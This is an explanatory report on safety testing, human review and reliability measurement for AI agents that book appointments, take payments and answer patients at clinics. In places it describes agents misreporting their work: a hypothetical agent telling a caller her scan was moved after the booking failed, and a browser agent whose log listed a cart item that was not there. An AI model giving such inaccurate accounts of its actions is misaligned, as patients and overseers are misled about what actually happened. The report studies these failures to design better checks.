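# Safety tests for AI agents that book, pay and answer patients without human review

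## What it means for an AI agent to act without human review

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it change records or send messages. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces more text. Unlike an automated phone line that takes every caller through the same menu, an agent accepts a request in the caller's own words and can complete a new booking or a payment within one conversation.

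Some American hospitals and clinics put such agents on their phone lines and websites in 2025 and 2026. Their appeal is that they can handle routine calls. An Amazon Web Services (AWS) director quoted in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) says health systems tell AWS, which sells them agents, that up to 60 percent of patient calls concern routine things such as appointments, refills and opening hours. Often no staff member approves an agent's actions before they take effect. A receptionist who had to approve each booking would save little time compared with making it herself.

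### A call to a clinic

Suppose a patient rings her clinic on Monday evening, after the front-desk staff have gone home, and an AI agent takes the call. She wants to move Thursday's scan to the following week. The clinic charges a $50 deposit for the new slot, and she offers to pay it by card. She takes a blood thinner and asks whether she should stop it before the scan. She mentions in passing that her chest has hurt since the weekend, probably from carrying boxes.

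Before revealing or changing anything, the agent must check identity, which means establishing that the caller is who she claims to be (authentication) and that she may have this appointment moved (authorisation). Transaction integrity means that the clinic's systems release the old slot, hold the new one and charge $50 exactly once, and that the caller is told accurately what happened. The source version is the exact text of a policy or guideline in force at a stated time. It matters for the blood thinner because the radiology department may have replaced its preparation sheet since the agent's copy was current. The chest pain calls for escalation, which means the agent should stop and pass her to a person who can deal with it, even though she didn't ask for this.

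### Inside the agent

Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text. A program then assembles the model's input from the clinic's written instructions, the conversation so far, passages retrieved from the clinic's documents, and a list of available tools with the details each one requires. The model may output a reply, which the software reads to the caller, or a tool call. A tool call is a request in a fixed format, such as one to move appointment 4471 to Tuesday at 10:20. The software checks the request and either passes it to the booking system or refuses it. It then adds the outcome to the model's input and runs the model again.

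To change the calendar, the model produces a request, which an ordinary program can allow or block by fixed rules. The request is separate from what the model tells the caller, and the two can disagree. If a caller asks to move her Thursday scan and the booking system returns an error, the model may still reply "that's all moved for you", and she will hang up without knowing that the scan is still on Thursday.

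Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) counts the software around the model as part of the agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Besides the model, its instructions, memory and tools, IMDA lists three kinds of control. Access controls limit what the agent may see, use or change. Guardrails monitor and constrain its behaviour before, during or after an action. Human approvals hold an action until a person agrees to it. IMDA also lists a log of actions and decisions, without which nobody could later reconstruct what happened on a call.

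A clinic can write "never charge more than the deposit" into an agent's instructions, and a good model will mostly comply. If the clinic sets the limit in the payment program instead, any charge above the deposit fails, whatever the model produces. Kayser reports that AWS has built in deterministic rules, which give the same result every time, for situations that need a person. But these rules usually depend on an earlier, less certain step. A rule that sends patients with chest pain to a nurse works only if the system first recognizes "it's a bit tight across here" as chest pain.

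### Reading, writing and answering

A read action only looks something up. A write action changes something outside the conversation, such as a booking, a refund or a prescription. Which actions an agent can take depends on the tools the clinic connects and the permissions it sets. An agent with read-only access to the calendar cannot double-book anyone, though it can still reveal a patient's appointment to her ex-husband. Some newer agents operate a computer through its screen, clicking and typing as an employee would. IMDA points out that such an agent can do anything a person can do with a computer and browser, so the clinic cannot prevent write actions just by leaving out the tools for them.

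Some help-desk tasks are serious write actions. Resetting a patient portal password, for example, is more serious than moving a scan because it opens a medical record to whoever holds the new password. *Eliminating patient hold times*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, describes a voice agent that resets passwords and recovers usernames for the patient portal at Catholic Health, a health system on Long Island. The agent "contains" 64 percent of these calls, meaning that they never reach a member of staff, though not necessarily that the callers got what they wanted.

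Answers to patients are hard to classify. The agent's reply to the question about the blood thinner changes no record, so a strict list of write actions would omit it, but the patient will act on it. Blood thinners prevent clots, and a patient who stops one for no reason runs a higher risk of a stroke. If the appointment turns out to include a biopsy, continuing the drug may cause bleeding. Her decision whether to take a tablet on Wednesday is as real a change as a new calendar entry, and the clinic is less able to reverse it.

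Answers are in one respect harder to make safe than bookings. A booking system will reject a slot that does not exist, but nothing stops a wrong answer from reaching the patient unless the clinic builds a check, and the error is recorded only in the transcript. This is a reason to treat an answer that a patient will act on as carefully as a write action. Answers with minor consequences, such as directions to the car park, need less care because a mistake delays the patient by only ten minutes.

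Atlantic Health, which runs hospitals in New Jersey, has dealt with part of the problem by approving the content in advance. Its press release (Atlantic Health, 2026) describes an agent that rings patients a week before a colonoscopy, confirms the appointment and can answer more than 80 approved clinical and operational questions without drawing on the internet. In the first 30 days, 43 percent of the patients it rang picked up and confirmed their identity, and 7 percent asked about the procedure. Approving the content settles whether an answer is right in general, but not whether the agent gives the right answer to a particular patient, whose other illnesses may mean the standard instructions don't suit her. The agent also speaks several languages and adjusts its tone, so the words a patient hears may differ from the ones a clinician read.

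### When a person looks

For the purpose of deciding whether to release it, an agent acts without human review when it has no prior review, meaning that nobody approves its action or answer before it takes effect. For example, the agent might reschedule a scan or answer a patient before any staff member sees the change or the answer. Staff may still check it afterward, which is called later review. If there is no review of either kind, nobody looks unless a patient complains or something visibly breaks.

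IMDA describes several levels of human approval for an agent's actions. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the next, the agent needs approval before significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. A looser level requires approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. At the loosest level, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. If a clinic required approval for every payment, the caller's $50 deposit would wait until Tuesday morning, but if it required approval only for payments above $200, the agent would take the deposit on Monday night.

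Whether a person reviews a case can also depend on its outcome. By early 2025, MUSC Health in South Carolina was using agents to complete 40 percent of its prior authorisations, the advance approvals that insurers require for some treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Prior authorizations, patient check-ins*, the agent enters an approval in the hospital's record system so that the patient can book, but sends a denial to a person. Staff can therefore focus on patients who would otherwise go without treatment, but an approval for the wrong scan could go unnoticed.

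Later review is more useful the longer a mistake stays reversible. If a clerk finds on Tuesday morning that the agent charged the deposit twice, she refunds $50. If she finds that it gave the wrong advice about the blood thinner, the patient may already have skipped a dose. By the time she finds the remark about chest pain, twelve hours have passed. An organisation can phase out prior review as evidence comes in, as Utah's 2026 prescription pilots do, but a next-day check is too late for some errors.

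### Tests before release and checks during the call

When no person reviews an action beforehand, tests and software have to do the reviewer's work. A release test is one that a system must pass before the clinic allows a type of action without prior review. For example, the clinic might put the agent through several hundred invented calls and count how often it moved the right appointment. A run-time check applies to each action just before it happens. It might confirm that the date of birth matches the record, that the slot is still free, or that the charge equals the deposit the caller agreed to. Either kind is a safety gate if failing it blocks the unreviewed action.

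A clinic needs both release tests and run-time checks. A high success rate in a release test doesn't help the one caller whose appointment goes wrong. A run-time check can protect that caller, but only from errors that software can recognise. Software can easily compare $50 with $500, but it has much more trouble with the chest pain, because an agent that misses the remark makes no tool call to check. At the conference Kayser covered, Amazon's clinical AI chief described a partial remedy. In the company's Health AI assistant, separate AI systems monitor conversations for potentially unsafe responses, and clinicians carry out continuing reviews. These monitoring systems can also miss things, so they need their own release tests.

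Release tests also go out of date. A result from March covers the model, instructions and documents the clinic had then. If the radiology department changes how it books a certain scan in April, somebody has to check whether the agent follows the new procedure. IMDA recommends that organisations test agents before deployment for accurate execution, adherence to policy and use of tools, then roll them out gradually and monitor them continuously.

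### What health systems run today

Large health systems already use agents for parts of the Monday call. At Temple Health in Philadelphia, an AWS agent has verified patients' identities on thousands of calls a week since June 2026, and Kayser reports that the hospital group plans to extend it to prescription management and password resets. AWS says its agents give no clinical advice and transfer urgent or frustrated callers to staff. Duke Cancer Institute is moving closer to clinical work by putting a voice agent on the nurse triage line at all eight of its North Carolina sites. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds in an earlier pilot. That drop could mean that the agent sorts calls well, or that some patients who needed a nurse quickly had to wait for one.

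Astrana Health, a California group with more than 20,000 providers in its organisation and affiliated network, still needs people to work alongside its AI agent. TechTarget's *AI fills front office staffing gaps, but who manages the AI?* describes practices where AI answers patients' calls, books and reschedules appointments and deals with general questions. People take over when a request becomes too complex or a patient asks for a person. Some tasks need both. For example, if the agent books an appointment for the next day, a team member still has to notify the doctor. Staff at the supplier, Third Way Health, carry out later review by confirming that appointments were booked and checking calls that went badly. They also repeatedly test whether the agent follows changes in a practice's procedures.

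Astrana owns part of Third Way Health, so both companies have an interest in reporting good results. Astrana's transformation officer reports about 40 percent more visits per provider per day, but the group also improved its internal processes over the same period, so the figure does not show how much the agent contributed. Third Way Health's chief executive told TechTarget that practices buy AI because they are short of staff, but then have not budgeted enough staff to review it. This claim is more persuasive because it hardly helps his sales. In a survey of 200 practice executives that his company commissioned, 59 percent called the continuing need for human backup a challenge, and only 7 percent described their practices as fully staffed and stable.

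Community Health Network, an Indiana health system, distinguishes clinical from non-clinical uses of AI in its own account, *Where AI meets human care* (2026), published by its software supplier, Qualtrics. A person stays in the loop for clinical uses, where AI never replaces medical judgment, but AI operates autonomously in non-clinical work, including helping patients find their way to an appointment. On the booking site for the network's urgent care centres in Walgreens shops, when a patient abandons a booking partway, an agent asks how far they will travel and when they are free, then offers alternatives.

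The network's scheduling goes further. In *What's next for healthcare contact centers?* (2025), a blog post by the supplier Notable, one of the network's managers describes how an incoming fax becomes an order in the patient's medical record, which triggers an automated call to book the mammogram. "None of that involves a human," he says. Staff take over the call when a patient asks for a particular site.

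Clinical and non-clinical work can be hard to separate. Patients on the urgent care site must tick a box to confirm that their symptoms are not an emergency, and many get stuck because they miss it. A manager explains in TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?* that the agent notices the problem and shows them how to go back and tick the box. Under the network's scheme, this belongs on the autonomous track because it is help with a form. But the box concerns a clinical question, and some patients may have left it empty on purpose. The network also hopes that patients will one day text a single number to reschedule, ask about a worrying symptom or request a refill. A patient could then do all three in one message, and the agent would have to identify the clinical part before it could apply any rule about clinical work.

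## Which actions need a test, and what human review is worth

A clinic needs less evidence before it lets an agent give out its opening hours than before it lets one renew prescriptions. How much it needs depends on four properties of the action. The first is severity, or how bad the worst plausible error would be. The second is reversibility, or whether the clinic can undo the effect, and for how long. The third is whether an error could affect people who never spoke to the agent and so cannot correct it. The fourth is how long it would take for anyone to notice an error.

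An action is high-stakes if its worst plausible error is severe and the clinic can't count on correcting it in time. Correction may fail because the effect is permanent, because it falls on someone who is absent, or because nobody notices before the harm is done. A high-stakes action needs its own release test before the clinic stops reviewing it in advance. When the worst error is mild, how easily the clinic can correct it matters much less, and a general test plus some later review are usually enough.

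| Action | Worst plausible error | Can the clinic undo it? | Who else bears it? | When would someone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving opening hours | A wasted trip | No, but little is lost | Nobody | On arrival |
| Rescheduling a routine visit | A missed visit | Usually | Hardly anyone | By the day of the visit |
| Cancelling a scarce slot | Months without treatment | Only until another patient takes it | The next patient in the slot | Perhaps not until the day |
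| Refunding $50 | Money to the wrong person | Usually | Nobody | When someone checks the accounts |
| Changing an address | Medical letters reach a stranger | Not once he has read them | Others in the household | After weeks |
| Giving a test result | A patient with cancer hears that she is clear | Only if she learns in time | Sometimes her family | Possibly after a year |
| Refilling a prescription | A harmful drug or dose | Until she takes it | Rarely anyone | At the pharmacy, or after harm |
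| Advising on medication | A stroke or a serious bleed | Until she acts on it | Rarely anyone | Often only after harm |

By this rule, the first two actions and the refund are low-stakes and the other five are high-stakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) also recommends sorting by type of action. Shi and DiFranzo consider this more useful than giving an agent a single level of autonomy, because the same agent can perform both trivial and consequential actions.

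### Cases that are hard to place

An agent can use the same tool call to reschedule a routine visit or to give up a scarce slot. A patient who moves a skin check loses a week. If the agent mistakenly moves an appointment at a transplant clinic with a six-month waiting list, another patient may take the slot within minutes, and the clinic can then restore it only by taking it from that patient. The clinic therefore has to classify the action by the appointment as well as by the tool, and the booking program needs a record of which slots are scarce.

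An address change can cause harm that the clinic cannot undo, even though it looks like clerical work and the database entry can be reversed in seconds. The harm comes from letters posted to the new address before the correction. If a man redirects his former wife's letters to himself and learns her diagnosis, restoring the old address does not change what he knows. Shi and DiFranzo make a similar point about software, where reverting a file does not retract a version that the developer has already released. They want developers to describe "undo" in terms of consequences.

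Giving a test result changes no record, but telling the wrong person cannot be undone. If the agent tells the right patient that her scan was normal when the report recommends a repeat, she has no reason to ring back. A clinic could reduce the risk by letting the agent read out only results that a clinician has marked as normal and released, which would leave mainly the risk of telling the wrong person.

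Withholding a refill can also do harm. A patient who runs out of epilepsy tablets on Saturday because the agent put her request aside until Monday may have a seizure on Sunday, so passing every doubtful refill to the office queue is not always the cautious choice. A pharmacist also checks the prescription and may well spot a wrong dose, but she may not know that the patient has missed the blood test it depends on.

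A single refund is low-stakes, but an agent that misreads the refund policy may misread it on every call, and 400 wrong refunds of $50 come to $20,000. A daily limit in the payment program keeps the total small.

### Whether the reviewer sees the error

The usual safeguard for a high-stakes action is to have a person review it first. Toro-Tobon (2026) notes in *Clinician in the loop* that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The argument for this assumes that the reviewer will see any error, has time to look, has the evidence to judge, and can stop the action. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* reports on a commentary with a similar list, which separates the authority to challenge the system from the practical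 ability to intervene.

Biro and colleagues tested the first premise in a simulation published in 2025, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

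PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90 percent called the drafts trustworthy. At least 13 physicians missed each error, but only seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited the draft without correcting the error. A record that the reviewer edited a reply is therefore weak evidence that she checked it.

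This was a small simulation with only four faulty drafts. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so there is no way to tell from it how many mistakes they would have made writing alone. The error rate, four in 18, was also much higher than a clinic should accept from a system it uses. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, says clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely makes errors, and miss the few it makes. A clinic therefore can't assume that a reviewer who catches a third of a poor agent's errors will catch the same share of a good agent's.

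The concern predates these experiments. AHRQ PSNet's *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024) summarises a commentary of the same title in the medical journal JAMA, in which Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter say human vigilance is unreliable and suggest designs to support it. Because the commentary is an argument, the experiments are better evidence of the size of the problem.

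*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one such experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but still fell from 82 to 46 percent on a task they did for a living.

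Reviewers may also fail to notice that a whole system has gone wrong, such as after a faulty update. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90 percent to zero. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 percent. Only six of the 48 said without being asked that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly.

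Half-blind review still caught some errors in that experiment. In the final block the AI was always wrong, and the physicians overrode it with the correct answer somewhat more than half the time. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes a procedure in which one group had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer. This popular remedy did not help. In the final block that group scored 52 percent, against 65 percent for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Neely notes that this was a laboratory task on one skill, that 38 percent of participants were still in training, and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

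### Time, evidence and the power to stop

Checking also takes time. In simulations covered by *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical notes, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft. At that rate, 100 drafts would take seven and a half hours. Bookings should be much quicker to check, but there are more of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex.

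In a Lancet viewpoint of June 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review often ends in cursory approvals. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, quotes their observation that clinicians in many poorer countries have very large patient loads, which makes continuous oversight unrealistic there. The viewpoint is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure how often approvals are cursory. A clinic could measure this itself by recording how long each approval takes, since a clerk who approves a refill in three seconds can't have opened the patient's record.

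Reviewers often see only the agent's own account of what it did, and more time would not help them if that is all they check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that operates a web browser. One of them had it order a pizza and two side dishes. He believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. In a harder task, working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

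The researchers then designed a new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, and tested it on another 12 people. These participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than before. With only 12 people in each study, the researchers could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the result gives a clinic reason to be suspicious if its staff say a new review screen makes them feel surer.

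Programmers have the same trouble. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent missed defects while feeling confident, because they ran generic checks unsuited to finding them. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a problem for medication advice, because to check the answer about the blood thinner, a nurse needs the patient's record and the current preparation sheet, and ideally the transcript of the call. If her screen shows only the question and a fluent reply, she is likely to approve the reply.

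A reviewer can stop an action only if the review comes before it. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". The reviewer must also be able to say no without taking on too much extra work or legal risk. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule benign after an AI tool has flagged it as highly suspicious. If she overrides the tool, she must document and justify her decision, and she faces liability if the tool proves right. If she accepts its output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. She has the authority to overrule the tool, but the extra work and risk of liability give her a reason to agree with it.

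### What imperfect review still offers

A reviewer who catches only some errors can still be better than none. If an agent gets 30 of 1,000 replies wrong and its reviewers catch a third of the errors, as Biro's physicians did, ten fewer patients receive a wrong answer. Reviewers sometimes do far better. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 percent of the AI's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the AI usually spotted them, and the combination made fewer errors overall.

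The difference probably comes from the evidence the reviewer has. Someone correcting a dictated note can compare it with what the speaker said, and a cardiologist with the test report can see that it never mentions the feature the AI describes. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. Two of the four faulty drafts in Biro's simulation had errors of this kind. A clinic can therefore expect more from a reviewer who compares a proposed refill with the prescription than from one who judges whether a reply sounds right.

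Review can also catch problems that nobody thought to test for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while they run, because developers can't list every sequence of actions an agent might take and most organisations can't afford comprehensive testing. But it also argues that checking outputs alone does not reliably catch errors. This supports giving people a larger part in the work than approving the result at the end.

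Some authors defend human review because it keeps a person accountable. As UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports, the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. In their view, an AI cannot accept risk or take responsibility for an outcome. This is a good reason to keep a clinician responsible for refills and medication advice, but it has little bearing on who reschedules a scan.

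Toro-Tobon objects that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Abulibdeh and colleagues would move liability to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The critics seem right about this. A clinic can be accountable for what its agent does without having a nurse approve each reply. Blaming a nurse for missing an error that most of her colleagues would also have missed does little to protect the next patient.

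A clinic that relies on prior review should measure how good its reviewers are. Neely suggests mixing known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. If the nurses catch nine in ten wrong refills but only three in ten wrong answers, the clinic knows that review works much better for refills. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles for now. In the longer term, regulators would evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that must work without constant supervision.

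### What developers publish about stopping and repair

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents to learn how someone could stop a bad action or repair its effects. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Shi and DiFranzo describe a "reduced-supervision paradox", in which an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but accountability then depends more on the software that replaces human supervision.

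The documents were much clearer about what agents do than about how anyone can stop or correct them. Forty clearly described the tools through which the agent acts, and 37 described monitoring or a record of its steps. Only six clearly placed a checkpoint before a consequential action, and four showed a checker independent of the agent. Two clearly described recovery, meaning a way to undo or compensate for an effect, not just retry the task. One described how people could challenge an action and have it reviewed, but it concerned contestable AI in general rather than any particular agent.

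These low counts depend on a strict coding rule. Another 40 documents described checkpoints partially, often mentioning human review without making clear when it happens or for which actions. One researcher did the coding, and no second researcher completed a check of it. The sample is not representative because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and many of the papers were not written to describe safeguards. They state that their counts cannot show how often deployed agents have these controls or whether the controls work.

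The audit mainly gives a clinic choosing an agent a reason to ask the supplier for details. "Human oversight included" could mean that a nurse approves each refill before it reaches the pharmacy, or that someone reads a sample of transcripts at the end of the week. The clinic should also ask what happens to people who never used the agent. A patient who lost her slot because the agent confused her with another caller has no conversation to refer to, so Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each action an identifier that anyone affected can quote in a complaint.

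### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

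The listed uses include emergency patient triage, so Article 14 could apply to an agent that a hospital uses to decide how urgently a caller with chest pain needs care. It does not apply to an agent just because the agent gives opening hours, reschedules visits, refunds deposits or changes addresses. Refill decisions and medication advice are most likely to fall under it if the software counts as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. Reading out a result that a doctor has already released probably does not qualify, though interpreting one might.

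Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. If the decision relies on health data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

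Token human approval does not take a decision outside Article 22. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. They also gave access to health services as an example of a significant effect. The article could therefore cover an agent that refuses a refill, or one that cancels a scarce appointment because the patient has not paid her deposit. It would rarely cover a dispute over a $50 refund. Medication advice may fall outside it because the patient makes the decision herself, even though a wrong answer could cause a stroke.

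## How often the agent must succeed, and how to show it

If nobody reviews an agent's actions in advance, the clinic needs to know how often the agent gets them wrong. A release test can measure this by giving the agent realistic calls and using a fixed rule to decide whether each one ended correctly. Researchers have built public tests of this kind for shops, airlines, phone companies and banks. A clinic can copy the method but would have to write its own tasks for bookings and refills.

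### How τ-bench works

Many of these tests build on *τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025). One language model plays a customer and receives hidden instructions about who the customer is and what she wants. The agent under test receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or flight reservations. After the two converse, a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced, and the agent passes only if they match.

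In one airline task, the customer wants her latest booking to go to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If that is impossible, she wants to cancel and rebook. She has a basic economy ticket, which under the policy cannot be changed and can be cancelled only within 24 hours of booking. The agent has to look up the reservation, notice that she made it 21 hours ago, refuse the change, cancel the flight and book the new one. An agent that changes the destination fails the task, even though the customer gets what she asked for.

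For the Monday evening call to the clinic, the correct final state would be a free slot on Thursday, a booked slot the following week, one charge of $50 and an urgent message to a nurse about the chest pain. A program compares the actual final state with the correct one, so the clinic can run the same call hundreds of times without paying anyone to grade it.

### Succeeding every time

A language model can handle the same request correctly once and wrongly the next time, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k separate attempts. Programmers often use pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure suits someone who can pick the best of five drafts, but not a clinic whose agent takes payments, because each attempt may charge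 the patient.

To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for one task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The tester then averages these estimates over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs. There are ten ways to pick two of the five runs, and both runs succeeded in six of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60 percent. Squaring the observed 80 percent would give 64 percent, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the square by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

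Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^8 scores, as three agents that each average 95 percent show. The first succeeds 95 percent of the time on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.95^8, or about 66 percent. The second always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 90 percent of the time on the other half, so its pass^8 is about 72 percent. The third always succeeds on 19 tasks out of 20 and never on the last, so its pass^8 is 95 percent.

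If callers' requests resemble the test tasks, a caller who rings once faces the same 5 percent risk with all three agents. The clinic, however, can have staff handle the one task the third agent always fails and let the agent do the rest. The first agent could fail on any call, so the clinic can't eliminate its failures by withholding a particular type of request. This difference is the main reason for a clinic to look at pass^k alongside the average.

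The choice of eight attempts is arbitrary. If 400 patients a year ask for the same kind of change and the agent gets it right 99.9 percent of the time, the chance of a year without an error is only 67 percent.

### Several steps in one call

Reliability also falls as a call involves more steps. Suppose the agent has to check the patient's identity, move the appointment, take the deposit and tell the patient what happened. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four right about 96 percent of the time (0.99⁴), so something would go wrong for about 4 percent of callers.

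Some tasks are much longer. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking test whose tasks need 9.5 tool calls on average and up to 33. If each call had a 99 percent chance of success, an agent would complete a task of average length about 91 percent of the time and the longest about 72 percent.

The steps in a real call are rarely independent. A misheard surname can spoil every later step of the same call, which concentrates the errors in fewer calls, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimates how often whole calls succeed. But if the clinic tests each step separately with clean inputs, it never sees what the payment step does after an earlier mistake, and the multiplication may overestimate success. The clinic can avoid both problems by testing whole calls.

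Some steps also matter more than others. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) separated write actions, which change the database, from other steps in agents' attempts at τ-bench. Each additional wrong write action cut the odds of success by up to 92 percent in the airline tasks and up to 96 percent in the retail tasks. For an agent with a 90 percent chance of success, or odds of nine to one, a 92 percent cut leaves a chance of about 42 percent. This fits how τ-bench is scored, since the scoring program checks the database. The clinic therefore has reason to report errors in bookings, charges and refills separately from lookup errors.

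### What a clean record proves

An agent that handles 100 test calls without a failure could still have a true failure rate well above zero. If it fails with probability p on each call, the chance of n calls in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent, which is about 3/n. For 100 calls without a failure, the bound is about 3 percent, because an agent with that failure rate would still get through all 100 about one time in 20.

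To get the upper bound on the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the clinic needs about 30,000 calls without a failure. A single failure among them raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the clinic would then need roughly 47,000 calls in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. Testing alone soon becomes impractical for very rare harms. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing this through trials would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic error.

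The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the calls the agent will get. Both assumptions fail easily.

Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. A clinic that writes 30 calls and runs each 1,000 times has 30,000 results, but if all 30 patients have a single appointment, the results don't show how the agent handles patients with two. In the worst case, where an agent either always or never succeeds on a given task, the clinic has only 30 independent trials and a bound of about 10 percent. The extra runs are still useful for pass^k, but writing new calls is more useful for the bound.

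Even a random sample can include too few calls from a small group of patients. If 2 percent of a clinic's patients speak Haitian Creole, 100 randomly chosen calls will include about two from Creole speakers. Even if the agent handles both correctly, that result is compatible with a failure rate of 78 percent for the group. To make any claim about such groups, the clinic has to test the agent on each one separately. It also has to retest after any change to the model or its instructions.

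Repeated testing can let an agent that fails too often pass by chance. An agent that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing a test that demands 100 clean calls. If the supplier tests ten slightly different versions, none of them really better, the chance that at least one passes is 39 percent. The clinic should therefore ask how many attempts came before the result in the supplier's brochure. Reusing the same calls is worse, because the supplier can fix how the agent handles those calls without fixing the underlying fault.

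Test cases can also leak by accident. A Princeton leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, dropped its results for one agent design because the file of worked examples given to the agent contained cases from the test.

### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested whether newer models are also more dependable. They evaluated 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks such as web research. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each request five ways without changing its meaning, changed the format of the tools' data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent.

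Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on the airline customer-service tasks but barely changed on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think the more structured airline tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, which would be encouraging for appointment booking.

The models handled broken tools and unfamiliar data formats well, but many were sensitive to wording. An agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". For a clinic this may be the more worrying weakness, because callers will word the same request in hundreds of ways, while its booking system fails in only a few. The models also gave different results when they repeated the same task, even where the researchers had turned off the setting that adds randomness. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

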